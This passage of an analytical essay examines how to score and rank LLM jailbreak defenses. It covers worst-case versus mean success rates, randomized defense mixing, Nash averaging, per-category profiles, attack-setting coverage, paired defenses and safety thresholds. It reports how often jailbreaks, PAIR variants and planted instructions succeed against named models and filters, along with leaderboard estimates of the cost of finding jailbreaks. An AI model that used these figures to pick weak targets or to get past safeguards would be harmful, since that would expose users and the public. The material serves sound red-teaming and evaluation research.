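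One objection is that the worst attack tried is not necessarily the worst possible. Most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke were first reported to have near-zero attack success rates, and those were the highest rates anyone had found at the time. A measured worst case is therefore only a lower limit on what attackers can do, and a new attack can change the ranking. If someone found an attack that beat trained refusal 65% of the time, that defense would drop from first to second in the invented table.

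The maximum also tends to grow with the number of attacks tested, as Chouldechova and colleagues note. Suppose success rates against a defense follow a bell curve with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 10 attacks will average about 45%, and the highest of 50 about 52%. A developer who tests more attacks will then report a worse score for an equally good defense. Sampling error also raises the maximum. If 20 attacks all have a true rate of 30% and each is tested on its own 50 requests, the highest measured rate will average about 42%.

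Many deployments also face mostly ordinary attackers. If nearly all of them resemble the beginner, the filter lets 5% of harmful requests through and trained refusal lets 20% through, but trained refusal still has the better worst-case score. For harms that add up, such as insults or spam, the total number of successes probably matters more than the single best attacker. Worst-case scores also cannot distinguish between defenses that each fail completely against some attack. CASCADE's six weaker defenses all have a worst case of 100 on Vicuna, although their means range from 74 to 96.

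### Choosing a defense at random

Using an idea from game theory, a developer can lower the worst case without building a new defense by picking among existing defenses at random for each request, with fixed probabilities. If the filter handles 20% of requests and trained refusal handles 80%, each attacker's success rate is the average of its rates against the two defenses, weighted by those percentages.

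| Attacker | Filter | Trained refusal | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 5% | 20% | 17% |
| Persistent attacker | 60% | 30% | 36% |
| Specialist | 20% | 40% | 36% |

The worst case falls from 40% to 36%, and no other mix of the three defenses does better. To see why, suppose that 40% of attackers are persistent and 60% are specialists. They succeed 36% of the time on average against the filter, 36% against trained refusal and 48% against the self-check, so they succeed at least 36% of the time against any mix. These averages can serve as scores, with the filter and trained refusal tied for first.

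The improvement assumes that the attacker can't see which defense is active and gets only one attempt per request. An attacker who could see the active defense, and who knew both the persistent attacker's and the specialist's methods, would succeed 60% of the time when the filter was on and 40% when trained refusal was on, or 44% overall. If attackers could instead retry as often as they liked, but a request that failed once against a defense always failed against it, the persistent attacker would eventually meet the filter on every request and succeed on at least 60% of them. Trained refusal alone would have kept the worst case at 40%.

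Balduzzi and colleagues proposed scores of this kind, called Nash averaging, because adding redundant tests doesn't change them. Adding a second persistent attacker to the invented table moved the filter from best to worst by the mean, but didn't change the random mix or its 36%. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with language models by adding copies of prompts that Gemini 1.5 Pro handled badly. Gemini stayed first by the game-theoretic scores even with 500 extra prompts, while its Elo ranking had already dropped considerably with 250 extra prompts.

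The drawback is that a few results can determine the scores. In the same study, a small subset of prompts that separate the best models heavily influenced the ratings. In the invented table, the beginner's results have no effect on the 36%, but if the specialist's rate against trained refusal were 50% instead of 40%, the lowest possible worst case would rise to 40%. The scores also depend on averaging percentages rather than logits. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) avoids that choice by using grades. It gives programs that play Atari games one of four grades on each game, and finds that one called Rainbow is the strongest even if an opponent chooses the games.

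### Profiles and partial rankings

A profile reports results separately for each kind of attack or request. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* argues for using profiles because the three Anthropic models it tested have different weaknesses. Persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded for 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation, while Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable on ransomware and software exploits. Fable 5 was the hardest to break overall but the worst of the three on misinformation.

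Profiles can also cover the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, planted instructions failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With added safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%. An average of these numbers would be of little use to someone who needs the model only for coding.

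Comparing categories within a profile is riskier than comparing models. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the requests in one category may be like a beginner's test and those in another like a graduate exam. A higher success rate for cybersecurity than for hate speech may then mean only that the cybersecurity requests were easier to get answered. Comparing two models within one category avoids this problem.

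A partial order ranks one defense above another only if the attackers agree, and leaves the other pairs unranked. The invented table has no ranked pairs, because at least two attackers disagree about every pair. In CASCADE's table for Vicuna, most pairs can be ranked. Suppose one defense ranks above another if it does better by at least 10 requests against some attack and never does worse by that much. This rule ranks 43 of the 66 pairs. In another 21, each defense does better than the other by at least 10 requests against some attack, and in the last two, no difference reaches 10 requests. No defense ranks above WildGuard on requests or any of the three answer filters, so a leaderboard could present those four as a top group instead of numbering them from one to four.

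A minimum gap like this can produce rankings that contradict one another. A may be worse than B, and B worse than C, by less than the minimum, while A is worse than C by more than the minimum. This doesn't happen in CASCADE's table, but each new table needs to be checked for it.

Ranks can also be reported with intervals. Suppose one attack succeeds on 10, 20, 28, 32 and 55 of 100 requests against five defenses, with a separate sample of requests for each. After a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons, the first defense is clearly better than the third and fourth, and all four are clearly better than the fifth, but the other differences are unclear. The first defense could therefore rank 1 or 2, the second anywhere from 1 to 4, and the third and fourth anywhere from 2 to 4, while the fifth ranks last.

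More requests would narrow these intervals, but the intervals describe only how the defenses rank against that one attack. To see how much a ranking depends on the choice of attackers, researchers can leave out one attacker at a time. In the invented table, the self-check has the lowest mean without the specialist, the filter has the lowest without the persistent attacker, and trained refusal has the lowest without the beginner. So each defense can come first, even though the percentages have no sampling error.

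### Reporting the whole distribution

A single attack method usually has several settings, and papers often report only the most successful one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose publishing the success rate for every setting tested, with the best, the mean and two new measures. The first is the variant sensitivity measure:

(best rate − mean rate) / best rate.

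The first measure is 0 if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. The second, union coverage, is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds.

They tested nine settings of PAIR, an attack that revises its prompts, and 36 settings of an attack that teaches the target a made-up code. The table gives some of the results on 100 requests.

| Attack and target | Best setting | Mean | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
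|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| Code on Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Code on Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Against Llama, the attack's best single setting broke about one request in six, but more than two in five requests were broken by at least one setting. A developer who saw only the first figure would underestimate the threat. Maple and colleagues use this gap to answer the objection that only the best setting matters. They agree that the best setting's score is useful, but an attacker who tries several settings can break more requests than any one setting does.

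Both measures depend heavily on which settings researchers include. On Mistral, 30 of the 36 settings of the code attack had success rates of at most 28%. Without them, the mean rises to about 66% and the variant sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.19, although the attack is the same. Union coverage, like a maximum, can't fall as researchers add settings, and each added setting gives the attacker more tries. On Mistral, the 88% for PAIR comes from three runs with different instructions, and the 69% comes from one. Running the best setting three times would show how much of the gap is due to the different instructions rather than the extra tries, but the published results don't include that comparison.

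The same summary works for defenses, with attackers in place of settings. In the invented table, the gap between worst case and mean, divided by the worst case, is 0.53 for the filter, 0.55 for the self-check and 0.25 for trained refusal. The mean therefore predicts what any one attacker will achieve better for trained refusal than for the other two defenses.

### Combining defenses

Crossings make single rankings especially misleading for choosing which defenses to combine. If an attack must get past two defenses, and neither changes how the other behaves, it can't succeed more often against the pair than against whichever one it beats less often. In the invented table, this gives the following upper limits.

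| Pair | Beginner | Persistent attacker | Specialist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and self-check | 5% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Filter and trained refusal | 5% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Self-check and trained refusal | 10% | 15% | 40% | 40% |

The filter and the self-check form the pair with the lowest limit, even though their individual worst cases are the highest (60% and 70%). Each stops the attacker who beats the other. A developer who picked the top two defenses from a worst-case leaderboard would instead choose trained refusal and the filter.

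CASCADE's results are similar. WildGuard's worst case is 60 when it filters requests and 65 when it filters answers. Choosing between the two filters at random, with the request filter used 42% of the time, would lower the worst case to about 47. Using both filters every time would lower it to at most 38 if the attacks stayed the same. An adaptive attacker would look for prompts that beat both filters, so neither figure is guaranteed. Using both filters also blocks more harmless requests than using one, which is the main reason to choose between them at random instead.

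If one of two defenses is harder for every attacker to beat, an attacker's success rate against both together can be no higher than its rate against the harder one. The easier defense may still stop some attacks that the harder one misses, but researchers would have to publish which requests each defense stopped to show this, because a table of success rates can't.

### Leaderboards and safety thresholds

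FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker would need more than $14,000 to find one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. The estimate for Grok 4.5 is $58, or $24 for cyberattacks alone. These estimates assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and FAR.AI held some attacks back from the test. It therefore calls its leaderboard a floor and not a certificate. A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is secure. FAR.AI adds that if one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will probably try another, so public safety depends largely on the weakest models within reach. A ranking of the strongest models is therefore of little use for measuring the risk to the public.

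Two correct scores for one model can match by coincidence and still measure different things. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cited a single rate to support its claim that GPT-6 Astra robustly refuses requests for help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore didn't refuse 8.5% of them. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reported 8.5%, but for how often planted instructions from Gray Swan succeeded within 15 attempts.

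The system card also reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of queries containing planted instructions in OpenAI's own tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Attacks therefore succeeded about 18 times less often, compared with about five times less often in the cyber tests and three times in Gray Swan's. Astra was harder to attack than its predecessor in all three tests, but the size of the improvement varied. OpenAI cautions that it built another set of fixed jailbreak prompts to beat its earlier models, so low scores for those models were expected.

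Even if defenses ranked in the same order for every attacker, whether a defense met a safety threshold would still depend on the attacker, because the threshold applies to the success rate and not just the rank. In the Rasch model, if one attacker beats a defense 5% of the time, an attacker one logit more skilled beats it 12.5% of the time, and an attacker two logits more skilled beats it 28% of the time. With ten independent tries, a 5% chance per try becomes a 40% chance of at least one success. To conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%, a developer needs 59 independent requests in which the defense never fails.

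xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) was the clearest policy built on one rate. It required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry before release. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized an earlier version for not specifying whether the queries included jailbreaks, and the later version didn't make this clear either. A model could therefore pass when tested on plain requests but still answer too many restricted queries from a competent attacker.

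While that policy was in force, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported harmful responses to 1% to 2% of requests when users attempted jailbreaks, and a 33% success rate for planted instructions. The threshold covered only biology and chemistry, so it didn't apply to the 33% figure. xAI replaced the policy in June 2026. Under its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI bases the final decision on a judgment of all the evidence, including testing by human experts and the reliability of the tests. This lets xAI consider several kinds of attacker, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model has passed.
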